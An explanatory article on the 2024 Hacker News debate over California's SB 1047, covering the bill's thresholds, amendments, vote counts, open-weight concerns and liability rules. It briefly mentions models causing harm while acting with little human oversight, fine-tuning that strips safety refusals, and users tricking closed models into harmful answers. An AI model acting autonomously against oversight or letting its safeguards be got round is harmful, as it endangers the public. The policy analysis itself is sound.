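# The Hacker News debate over California's AI safety bill SB 1047, February to September 2024

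## The bill and the Hacker News threads about it

California State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model had helped someone build. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) judged it the most controversial of the AI bills the legislature passed that summer. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of today's AI, supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

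Many of the people the bill would have affected, or who believed it would affect them, argued about it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers and startup founders.

### Hacker News

Paul Graham started Hacker News in 2007. Y Combinator, the startup investment firm that Graham co-founded, owns the site and pays its moderators. Users submit links, mostly about software, business and science, and other users vote them up and comment on them. A submission and its comments form a thread. Votes and age largely determine a submission's rank on the front page, and so how many people see it.

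Votes also move comments up or down the page. Only users who have earned enough points from others can downvote, and comments with low scores fade to grey. In the thread on Newsom's veto, one commenter who had called the decision an own goal for humanity later added a guess about why the comment was being downvoted. Only a comment's writer can see its score, so other readers can see how comments are ordered but not how many people agreed with them.

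Hacker News moderators ask for curious, civil conversation. They can push a submission down the page or merge duplicate threads, and users can flag anything they think does not belong. Y Combinator, which runs Hacker News, campaigned against the bill in June 2024. The moderators have long said that they intervene less when a story concerns their employer, but outsiders cannot check this against a full log because the moderators do not publish one.

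Most users write under pseudonyms, and the site doesn't require proof of identity. In the veto thread, one person wrote as a researcher in the field, and another as the owner of an AI company who would have considered leaving California. Either may be true, but readers can't tell from the thread. They also can't tell whether anyone on the other side has a hidden interest.

### What the bill would have required

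The final bill applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and cost more than $100 million. A commenter in the veto thread pointed out that the computing threshold was higher than the amount used to train GPT-4, then the best-known large model. The bill applied wherever the company was based, so long as it did business in California.

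Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent that. The bill defined four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
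- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same toll from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

Under the definition, a developer would not have been responsible for harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or for harm done by other software to which the model had not materially contributed.

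The bill would also have required developers to file statements of compliance, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General. Firms renting out large amounts of computing power would have had to check who was buying enough of it to train a covered model. The bill would have given legal protection to employees who reported dangers. It also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups.

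### How the text changed

Wiener and the committees amended the bill repeatedly, so a claim about it that was correct in April could be wrong by September. The table lists the main stages.

| Text | Models covered | Standard of care | Penalties | Supervising body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations in 2024, or similar performance on standard tests | Rule out hazardous capabilities (a "positive safety determination") or follow a list of safeguards | Up to 10% of development cost excluding labor, 30% for later violations; perjury for false certification | New Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology |
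| April and May | More than 10^26 operations in 2024, or enough computing to match such a model | As before, with the first route renamed the "limited duty exemption" | As before | As before |
| 3 July | More than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million; also heavily fine-tuned versions | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk of critical harm | Up to 10% of training cost, then 30%; perjury for false certification | Frontier Model Division under a new Board of Frontier Models, in the Government Operations Agency |
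| Late August (final) | As in July, but fine-tuned versions only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million | "Reasonable care" | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%; no perjury | Board of Frontier Models and the Government Operations Agency, without the division |

The law firm Pillsbury (2024) gave the same summary of the final penalties and named the Attorney General as the enforcer. The bill would have given new work to the existing Government Operations Agency, but Pillsbury mistakenly wrote that it would establish the agency.

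The change that mattered most to the Hacker News debate was an amendment of 5 June that added a cost threshold, a dollar figure below which a model was exempt. Earlier versions of the bill also covered models that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Because training methods improve, a later and much cheaper model might have met that description. After the amendment, the bill covered a model only if it exceeded both the computing threshold and the cost threshold. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model through further training, had no cost threshold of its own until August.

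Much of the wording around these clauses stayed the same, which made it easy to miss how much the bill had changed. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in what appears to be the 16 April version, opens with findings on California's lead in AI and the technology's promise for medicine and wildfire forecasting. The final text opens with the same findings.

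Some commenters were still arguing from an old version of the bill on the night of the veto. One objected that its definition of an "artificial intelligence model" covered nearly every computer program ever written, and quoted a passage about machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". That passage came from the February text and was not in the bill Newsom vetoed. By August the legislature had replaced it with a definition of artificial intelligence based on a system's degree of autonomy and its ability to infer outputs from inputs. The new definition was also broad, and the commenter conceded that the term "covered model" narrowed the bill's reach, so the objection may still have applied.

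### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, with seven of the forty senators not voting, according to *Votes* (2024) on the legislation-tracking site LegiScan. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, gives the same 32–1 count. That committee then approved the bill 8–0, and a second Assembly committee approved it 9–1 on 2 July. Wiener announced the last large set of amendments on 15 August, in response to criticism from industry.

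Accounts disagree on the tally of the Assembly vote of 28 August. Fortune (2024) reported 41–9 the same day, while the Office of Senator Scott Wiener announced 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The tally still cited is 48–16, and the roll on the bill tracker FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), also has 48 ayes.

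The counts most likely differ because Assembly members may, by custom, add or change their votes after the result is known, as long as the outcome stays the same. Fortune's 41 is the number of ayes a bill needs to pass the 80-member Assembly, so its count probably dates from the moment of passage. The other two counts both add up to 64, and one member switching from aye to no would turn the first into the second.

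Because the Assembly had amended the bill, the Senate had to vote on it again on 29 August. The senator's office gave the result as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The commonly used figure is 30–9, and a single late aye would explain the difference. None of these differences affects the outcome, but someone on Hacker News who quoted 49–15 was repeating an official announcement.

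### The threads beside the calendar

In the veto thread, a commenter listed ten earlier Hacker News threads about the bill, with the month and number of comments for each.

| Month in 2024 | In the legislature | Threads listed, with comments |
|---|---|---|
| February | Introduction, 7 February | "On the Proposed California SB 1047" (115) |
| April | New text, 16 April; committee approval, 23 April | "Call-to-Action on SB 1047" (103); "SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety" (190); "California Senate bill to crush OpenAI competitors fast tracked for a vote" (16) |
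| May | Committee approval, 16 May; Senate passage, 21 May | "Misconceptions about SB 1047" (35); "California residents: call your legislators about AI bill SB 1047" (11); "California Senate Passes SB 1047" (42) |
| June | Cost floor, 5 June; committee approval, 18 June | "California AI bill becomes a lightning rod" (2); "Y Combinator, AI startups oppose California AI safety bill" (8) |
| July | Committee approval, 2 July; new text, 3 July | None |
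| August | Last amendments; passage by both houses | None |
| September | Veto, 29 September | "OpenAI, Anthropic, Google employees support California AI bill" (26) |

The ten threads contain 548 comments, more than half of them (309) in the three April threads. The seven threads opened before June contain 512 comments, so nearly all of the listed discussion before the veto concerned a bill without the $100 million floor. The listed threads drew ten comments during the summer, while Wiener was rewriting the bill to meet the kinds of objections opponents had raised in spring.

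The three April threads opened within roughly a day of each other, judging by their item numbers. Hacker News numbers every submission and comment in one sequence, which advanced by about 10,000 a day between the February and September threads, and the April threads are fewer than 9,000 numbers apart. The largest began from an open letter by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, dated 29 April. The close timing suggests a shared alarm, possibly over the bill being "fast tracked" for a vote, as described in the title of the smallest thread.

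A vote was coming. On 23 April a Senate committee had approved the bill and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills will cost the state. But the rest of the phrase does not match the legislature's timetable. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) shows that the Appropriations Committee voted 7 to 0 on 6 May to place the bill on its "suspense file", a holding list for bills above a certain cost. The committee decides on all the listed bills at a single later hearing, where many die. SB 1047 came off the list on 16 May and reached the Senate floor five days later, 104 days after its introduction.

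Each of these steps also came close to its deadline, which suggests that the bill was not on a fast track. The April committee vote came three days before the deadline of 26 April. The Appropriations Committee acted one day before its deadline of 17 May, and the Senate passed the bill three days before the cutoff of 24 May. Both houses finished within the last four days of the session, and Newsom vetoed the bill one day before his deadline.

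The alarm still had some basis. No member of the Appropriations Committee voted against the bill on 6 May or 16 May, and only one senator did on the floor. A programmer who first heard of SB 1047 in the last week of April could well have thought it was being rushed through, since it had almost no opposition among legislators and a floor vote was due within a month. The legislative calendar left opponents little time to organize, as it does with every California bill.

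The "fast tracked" claim also seems to explain little of the April surge. The thread with that phrase in its title was the last of the three and drew 16 comments, while the call to action and Howard's letter, both posted earlier, drew the other 293. The approaching vote probably explains why people posted that week, and the larger threads' titles suggest that they argued about open-source AI and safety.

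### What survives of the discussion

The list of threads was posted by a commenter who asked others to add to it. It has no entry for the bill's passage in August, although both votes made national news. This is weak evidence that users didn't discuss the passage, since the list could easily be missing a thread. Comment counts are also a rough measure of interest. One person can write twenty comments, moderators can move comments between threads, and a submission that never reaches the front page may get two replies even if users care about its subject.

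The list gives the title, month and size of each of the ten earlier threads. The veto thread survives in much more detail, in a copy saved on 30 September 2024, the day after Newsom's decision. The copy lacks later comments and all usernames, so it is impossible to tell whether two similar remarks came from the same person. It has also lost the indentation that marked replies, so it is clear which comment answers which only where a writer quoted the line under dispute. Much of the discussion appears twice, so a simple count of the comments would be far too high.

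## Whether the bill threatened open-weight models and startups

Commenters who saw SB 1047 as an attack on open models and small companies often treated three claims as one. The strongest was that the bill banned open weights, meaning trained model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. A weaker one was that publishing weights would have stayed legal but become too risky for any sensible company. The third was that the bill directly burdened startups. A bill could do one of these without the others, and the evidence differs for each.

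### The claim of a ban

In the veto thread, one commenter said the bill would make it illegal to publish the weights of models above a certain size. Another replied that this was "nowhere in the bill" and blamed the bill's opponents for the confusion. A third quoted the definition of an "artificial intelligence safety incident" and argued that three of its four branches required developers to keep weights secret. Those branches covered the theft, malicious use or "inadvertent release" of weights, the failure of controls on modifying a model, and unauthorized use of a model to cause critical harm.

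This was the thread's best argument that the bill amounted to a ban, because it rested on the bill's wording, but it fails. The full definition appears in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the final text in a database of AI policy documents. The commenter left out its opening words, under which an incident counted only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Having such an incident was not itself a violation, and the only duty it triggered was for the developer to report it to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.

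"Inadvertent release" doesn't cover deliberate publication either, since a company that uploads weights for the public does so on purpose. The commenter had a better case on misuse, because a developer can hardly prevent it once strangers have the weights. But the duty to report covered only the model itself and derivatives "controlled by the developer", and the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative. On that reading, a developer would not have had to report misuse of a downloaded copy, because the developer would not control that copy.

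The clause that restricted publication applied to open and closed models alike. It barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. Whether it would have blocked many open models depends on how dangerous they turned out to be.

The bill's wording in April supported opponents' case better than the final text did. The 16 April version would have required developers of covered models without a limited duty exemption to guard against "misuse or unsafe modification", and it did not limit this duty to copies the developer held. Developers cannot stop people from modifying weights they have downloaded, so the duty came close to a ban on publishing the weights of those models. The exemption was also hard to get for an open model, because the developer had to rule out dangerous abilities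 that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned it. The final text required "reasonable" protections, and it covered copies and modified versions only if the developer controlled them.

The shutdown clause caused more alarm than any other. It required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a covered model, but a company that has published weights cannot shut down the copies on other people's machines. The April definition covered copies on any device in the custody, control or possession "of a person", without specifying which person. Y Combinator wrote that such requirements could amount to a "de facto ban" on open-source AI. Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that the requirement was never meant to apply once a model had left its developer's possession, and that a recent amendment made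 this "crystal clear".

At the start of August, the draft bill still did not make it quite clear whether the shutdown duty covered copies outside the developer's control. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), often called a16z, pointed out on 2 August that the draft limited the duty to controlled copies only for derivatives, not for the covered model itself. The practical gap was small, because a downloaded copy already counted as a derivative. Later that month the legislature added the missing words, and the final duty applied only to copies the developer controlled.

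Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued in *Guide to SB 1047* that it favored open models, contrary to what opponents claimed, because it gave them a special exemption from a rule that bound everyone else. He also thought it was a real danger that open models cannot be recalled, and the exemption did not remove that danger.

### Whether publishing became too risky

One commenter in the veto thread called Jeremy Howard's open letter of 29 April, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, the best-argued case against the bill. Howard wrote as the head of an AI research lab and a co-author of an influential paper on fine-tuning language models. The letter makes several objections, and the later amendments addressed some much better than others.

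Howard first argued that the definition of a covered model could include many open models that posed minimal risk. In the veto thread, another commenter quoted this sentence and asked which open models costing over $100 million Howard had in mind. The question was unfair because the letter dated from April, when the bill had no cost threshold and its rule on similar performance could have covered ever cheaper models. Even then, the worry was about future models. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* noted that no existing open model came near the compute threshold, except perhaps a large version of Llama 3 that Meta had yet to release. Meta released the Llama 3.1 version in July, and training it had taken 3.8×10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. The cost threshold added in June resolved most of this objection.

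Howard also complained of heavy requirements, including shutdowns, reporting and compliance with ambiguous "covered guidance". The April version required developers without an exemption to implement all such guidance, which included industry best practices. The final text required them only to "consider" it. It also dropped a power to charge developers fees, which Howard had listed among the bill's worst sections, but added annual outside audits for companies that remained covered.

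The objection about general-purpose tools is harder to answer. Howard compared a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm. If the law makes toolmakers responsible for misuse, he argued, only large firms with lawyers can afford to make tools. But he overstated what the bill required. The bill covered only catastrophic harms, and even the April text counted only those that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. Later versions lowered the standard to reasonable care, which a developer can meet without preventing every misuse.

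A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals by fine-tuning the model. The final bill required the developer's safety protocol to address this, and to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which supported the bill, doubted that an original developer could guarantee the safety of every version fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations. That was the threshold for passing responsibility to someone else, and it was almost a third of the computing that made a model covered by the bill. The committee cited figures suggesting that far less fine-tuning could change a model's behavior. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, and reported that fine-tuning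 begins to have an effect after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data.

Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published in July, argued that if Meta had to vouch for versions of its models that strangers had altered, the only sure way to comply might be to publish none. The newsletter compared this with asking truck makers to certify that no truck would ever carry a bomb. It was also unclear whether a court would let Meta weigh a model's benefits, such as its use in defending against cyberattacks, against the damage from one attack, and cautious lawyers would advise against taking that risk. In an August letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren also predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they faced liability for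 downstream misuse.

Supporters had two replies. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that reasonable care does weigh costs against benefits, and that courts already apply it to almost every other activity. He also told Understanding AI, more bluntly, that if the bill stopped a release, somebody should have stopped it anyway. That follows if the model is catastrophically dangerous, but not if it is merely useful to criminals as well as to everyone else, and a company's lawyers might not know in advance which kind they had.

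Howard also argued that less openness would mean less safety, because fewer outside experts could examine models and a few large firms would become single points of failure. Wiener gave the open-source community a seat on the bill's supervisory board, but no amendment could settle whether less openness would reduce safety. Access to a model lets researchers find flaws but also lets other people remove safeguards, and which effect matters more depends on what the model can do.

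The bill would have made open release riskier than closed release for any model above its thresholds. This claim is much better supported than the claim that the bill would have banned open release. A company can watch how people use a closed model, patch it and withdraw it, but it can't do this with copies of published weights that other people hold. The bill would still have required the company to judge in advance what strangers might do with those copies. Any estimate of how many releases this would have stopped is a guess.

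### Four cases for startups

A startup had duties of its own only if its model passed both thresholds, which were 10^26 operations and $100 million for training from scratch. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. The table applies these rules to four cases. The first two assume that the open model was itself covered, though no open model was in September 2024. For the fine-tunes, the table uses Understanding AI's mid-2024 price of roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations, or $1 million for 10^24.

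| Case | Enough computing? | Enough cost? | Who would have had duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million fine-tune of an open model | No, about 2×10^24 | No | The model's original developer, at most |
| $12 million fine-tune of an open model | No, about 1.2×10^25 | Yes | The model's original developer |
| $150 million run of 2×10^26 operations, released openly | Yes | Yes | The company that trained it |
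| Run of just over 10^26 operations, at $50 million | Yes | No | Nobody |

The bill appears to have contained a drafting error that affects the $2 million case. Zvi read the bill as leaving responsibility for such small fine-tunes with the original developer, which was surely the intention. But the definition of a derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, a cheap fine-tune was not a covered model, and it was a derivative only if someone had combined it with other software. This would have been a large loophole, because cheap fine-tuning is how people strip out safeguards. A court would probably have closed it, since the bill was to be interpreted liberally in line with its purposes. The startup had no duties on either reading.

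At 2024 prices, a startup that spent $12 million on fine-tuning would have used fewer than 3×10^25 operations and had no duties under the bill. If computing prices had fallen by about 60 percent, the same spending would have reached that threshold, and the startup would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that the bill gave developers.

The company in the $150 million case would have had the full set of duties, and its first statement of compliance would have been due within 30 days of release. It could have published the weights unless the risk was unreasonable, and it would not have had to shut down copies held by others. The developer also had to take reasonable care that the actions of the model and its derivatives could be traced back to them, "to the extent reasonably possible". That duty fits open release badly, because tracing may be limited once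 others can alter the weights.

A run of the same kind that cost only $50 million would not be covered at all. In the veto thread, one commenter predicted that training costs would fall, and likened the bill's computing threshold to declaring that 640KB of memory was all anyone would ever need "and outlawing anything more", an allusion to a famously short-sighted remark about personal computers often attributed to Bill Gates. Another commenter replied, correctly, that there were two thresholds and a model had to meet both. Because one of them was based on cost, cheaper training would have taken models out of the bill's reach. The objection would have been a good one against the April version of the bill. CalMatters, a California news organization, made a similar mistake in August when it described the thresholds as if meeting either were enough.

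A commenter, possibly the same one, replied that cost is a meaningless measure because the price depends on the buyer. The drafters had addressed this by using the average market price of cloud computing, regardless of what the company paid. A stronger objection would have been that companies might keep spending more on training. Falling prices help a startup stay under the bill's cost threshold if it wants to train a model like last year's, but they don't help if its spending rises with the rest of the industry's.

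From 2027, regulators could change the computing thresholds. Andreessen Horowitz argued that this power had no guardrails, so the thresholds offered startups little protection. But only the legislature could change the $100 million figure, which was in the statute and rose with inflation. Even if regulators had cut the computing threshold tenfold, the $50 million run would still have been exempt.

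Two of the firm's other arguments rest on misreadings. It cited three existing models above 3×10^25 operations as evidence that the law would soon cover many startups, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model, and the three had been trained from scratch. It also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Modifying a model might create a derivative, but the person became a developer only if the fine-tuning was large enough. The firm was right that the July text set no cost threshold for large fine-tunes; the $10 million figure was added after its letter. The firm also noted that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million. Raising that much did not mean spending it on computing for a single model, though a few startups were doing so.

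The four cases don't rule out indirect harm to startups. Startups that can't afford to train a large model build on free ones. If the bill had deterred Meta from publishing its models, they would have lost that supply even though the bill placed no duties on them. Tech Policy Press published a warning that this would devastate downstream developers, researchers and startups. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, a newsletter analysis, found that many opponents had ignored the thresholds meant to exclude small firms, but it described the risk of discouraging open frontier models as the more serious concern. The loss would have been limited, because models already published would have remained available and anyone could still have published a model trained for less than $100 million. Understanding AI said the market might split, with proprietary models at the top and much weaker open ones below.

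Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Databricks, told CalMatters that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, but Chinese labs still became leading producers of open-weight models.

### Regulatory capture and the companies' positions

Several commenters described the bill as regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to protect established firms from competitors. One wrote that when "someone commoditized your product", you make it illegal for them to keep giving it away. Another called the bill a torpedo against open models and said that OpenAI and Anthropic weren't worried about it.

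The companies' positions don't fit this account well. OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models and would gain most if free ones disappeared, opposed the bill, as did Meta, which gives its models away. Senator Wiener's office pointed out in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI's letter didn't criticize a single provision. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

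Anthropic comes closest to fitting the theory that established firms used the bill to hold back competitors. It offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it, and Zvi credited it with many of the August changes, so one established firm did shape the text. But the changes it sought included abolishing the proposed Frontier Model Division, and overall the August amendments made the bill less burdensome for everyone it covered, which makes that motive less likely.

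Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, also backed the bill. One commenter suggested that Musk wanted to eliminate free competition at the bottom of the market. Someone objected that Meta's free models also hurt OpenAI, the rival Musk was trying to catch.

A law can harm competition even if big companies oppose it. One commenter recalled that Google and Facebook had fought Europe's data protection law even though it increased their share of the market, perhaps because it shrank the market as a whole. SB 1047 might have worked the same way if it had discouraged open models. But that benefit to incumbents would have been unintended, while the commenters who spoke of regulatory capture alleged that the bill was meant to help them.

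Startup investors also had interests at stake, and they campaigned openly. In June, Y Combinator organized a letter against the bill. CalMatters reported that more than 130 startup founders backed the letter, while ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported support from over 140 companies. The signatories warned that the bill could hamper open-source AI and "undermine competition", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). Wiener replied that Y Combinator was among the first groups his office had consulted in 2023, and that it had yet to send detailed proposals. He told Fortune (2024) that the fight was like the Jets against the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*.

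In late July, Wiener went to Y Combinator's San Francisco headquarters to defend the bill before a skeptical crowd. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng spoke next and complained that he didn't know what the bill would require in practice. Wiener told the audience that the Frontier Model Division was negotiable, and the August amendments removed it. The listed Hacker News thread about the June letter drew only eight comments, so Y Combinator's campaign got little visible response on its own forum.

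## What developers would have been liable for

The legal risk of releasing a large model, open or closed, depended on which disasters the bill counted as a "critical harm" and how much precaution it required against them. In the veto thread, one commenter wondered whether the news article had exaggerated the dangers the bill covered, so they looked up the bill and posted its full definition of "critical harm".

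### Critical harm

The definition covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, and comparably grave harms. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also required that a covered model or a derivative have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. A cyberattack counted only if the model conducted it or gave "precise instructions" for it, and a model's own conduct counted only if the same conduct by a human would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The bill did not specify how many deaths counted as "mass casualties".

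The bill excluded three kinds of harm from the list: harm from publicly available information, harm by other software to which the model had not materially contributed, and harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide favorable to the bill, judges would often decide whether the third exclusion applied by asking whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway.

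The exclusion for public information replaced an earlier rule that a harm counted only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly privacy committee objected in its analysis that the earlier rule might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed many people, since the maker could have stabbed them just as easily with a knife.

Posting the definition gave commenters something specific to argue about. One asked what the "boogeyman" was and doubted that models held private information about infrastructure. Someone pointed to the exclusion for public information, and the next comment, apparently from the first commenter, reads "Ah, thank you, skipped over that part." In two other exchanges, commenters told people to search the page for the quotation.

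Commenters sometimes misread the bill. The reply about the bogeyman said the text was clearly aimed at future autonomous models, but only one branch required a model to act with little oversight. A chatbot that taught someone to build a biological weapon could fall under another. One commenter noticed this and wrote that the bill seemed to cover an ordinary chatbot that answered very dangerous questions a search engine could not. Someone replied that the bill excluded search-engine material, but the commenter had already allowed for that.

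### Vague standards, juries and ordinary software

A commenter thought that "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" could be "endlessly litigated". Another expected the vague wording to attract a horde of lawyers.

Reasonable care, the ordinary test of negligence, is the care a sensible person would take in the circumstances. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank, pointed out that the standard has hundreds of years of precedent behind it. Zvi argued that the alternatives, strict liability or a government checklist, were worse for developers. Under strict liability, they would pay for any harm however careful they had been. The bill also listed factors for courts to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those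 of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

This shows that the words had an established legal meaning, but the prediction of litigation still looks sound. Courts know what a careful driver does, but none had decided how much testing a careful company does before it releases a model that might help someone design a pathogen. Only a handful of companies would have had protocols to compare, and the first developers to be sued would have borne the legal costs of settling the question.

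The commenter who predicted a horde of lawyers also thought that big companies most feared an "emotional sob story" before a sympathetic jury. A second commenter replied that the definition of critical harm "explicitly excludes" a single death or injury. The definition has no explicit exclusion, but one death falls outside it because it is neither mass casualties nor a harm of comparable severity. The second commenter also overlooked the penalties clause, which a single death could trigger if a developer's violation caused it. Whether or not the bill passed, a grieving family could sue a company for negligence.

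One commenter complained that the definition of "artificial intelligence model" took in nearly all software, but the safety duties applied only to covered models, as the commenter partly conceded. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, quotes a nearly identical definition that was already in a federal law of 2020. In the final bill, the broad definition mattered mainly in the whistleblower clause, which protected a covered developer's employees when they reported catastrophic risks from any AI model, covered or not.

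### Blaming the toolmaker

Another commenter wrote that the law should instead hold people and companies liable "for using the tool to do evil". The California Chamber of Commerce likewise told legislators that the user who intended harm should be liable, because a developer could not foresee every use.

Andrew Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) developed this argument by comparing AI models to electric motors, which can go into blenders, electric cars, dialysis machines or guided bombs. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for any harmful use, Ng argued, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, and the public would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs. Ng thought nobody could tell whether an AI application was safe by examining the model inside it, just as nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor.

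When Ng wrote, the bill still used the term "hazardous capability", which the legislature later removed. Even that version asked for reasonable safeguards only against catastrophic uses. Zvi stressed that under the August text, a developer would be liable for a stranger's misuse only if the developer's own failure to take reasonable care had caused or materially enabled the harm. A comparable law for motors would apply only to a manufacturer that carelessly gave bomb makers something they could not get elsewhere. The bomb makers would still be liable, and SB 1047 likewise left all other laws against attackers in force.

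Ng had a better argument than his motor analogy. Developers knew of no way to stop people from removing an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and users could trick even closed models into giving harmful answers. If no precaution works, a developer with a dangerous model can either hold it back or release it and argue that nobody could reasonably have done more. The bill's ban on release at "unreasonable risk" suggested that the developer should hold it back. Ng thought that would stifle open-source developers.

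### Perjury and the limited duty exemption

The claim that the bill would send programmers to prison came from a provision that had been removed by September. Under the 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer could avoid most duties through a "limited duty exemption". To qualify, it had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. It then had to certify the basis for that judgment to the state under penalty of perjury. Developers without an exemption had to certify each year, also under penalty of perjury, that they were meeting their duties.

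A developer could claim the exemption before training the model, and a developer without an exemption could still train if it put the required safeguards in place. The Chamber of Commerce was therefore wrong to call the exemption a catch-22 in which a developer had to test a model to know whether it qualified, but could not train it until it knew. But the Chamber was right that the bill invited companies to swear to a model's abilities before the model existed. The Assembly privacy committee agreed that this was confusing. It also saw little sense in exempting some large models from a bill that treated large models as inherently risky, and it removed the exemption.

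Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", and another critic warned of prison for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". But perjury in California requires a person to willfully state as true something they know is false. Wiener replied that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model's performance were not perjury. The June text also treated a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith as compliant if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties.

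Brookings listed the jail claim among four significant misrepresentations of the bill. The others concerned how certain a developer had to be that a model was safe, the shutdown clause, and which companies the bill covered. Brookings also noted a more careful worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might use the perjury clause against a company. The prosecutor would still have had to prove a deliberate lie.

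The committee's June amendments ended the exemption but kept the penalty of perjury for the annual certifications. In August the legislature dropped that penalty, leaving California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. A commenter in the veto thread mocked a bill that "had to be" amended from criminal to civil responsibility for people working openly on models. The criminal penalty had applied only to lying to the state, not to research or to harm caused by a model. Brookings doubted that dropping the criminal penalty would make much practical difference, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even less often.

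### From assurance to care

The amendments also made the safety standard easier to meet. Before 5 June, a developer seeking an exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The June text changed this to reasonable assurance, and added that the phrase did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". In August the legislature replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care.

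An assurance standard requires the developer to have good grounds for believing that the model is safe. Under a care standard, a developer who takes every sensible precaution might comply while still unsure about the model. A group of Caltech researchers had called it "virtually impossible" to guarantee that no use of a model would be catastrophic. Brookings replied that the bill had not required such a guarantee, but thought the misunderstanding had probably helped to remove the stricter wording. It judged that the change increased legal certainty but made the standard somewhat less rigorous.

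Supporters overstated the bill too. The commenter who called the veto an own goal described SB 1047 as making companies responsible for damage or deaths "caused by their models". That would be strict liability, but under the final text a careful developer might not have been liable even if its model had contributed to a disaster.

### When the state could sue, and for how much

Only the Attorney General could seek penalties under the bill. In the 5 June text, a court could impose them for any violation from 2026 on, whether or not anyone had come to harm, but could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat. In the final text, a court could penalize developers for breaking the safety rules only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The injunction clause no longer mentioned harm.

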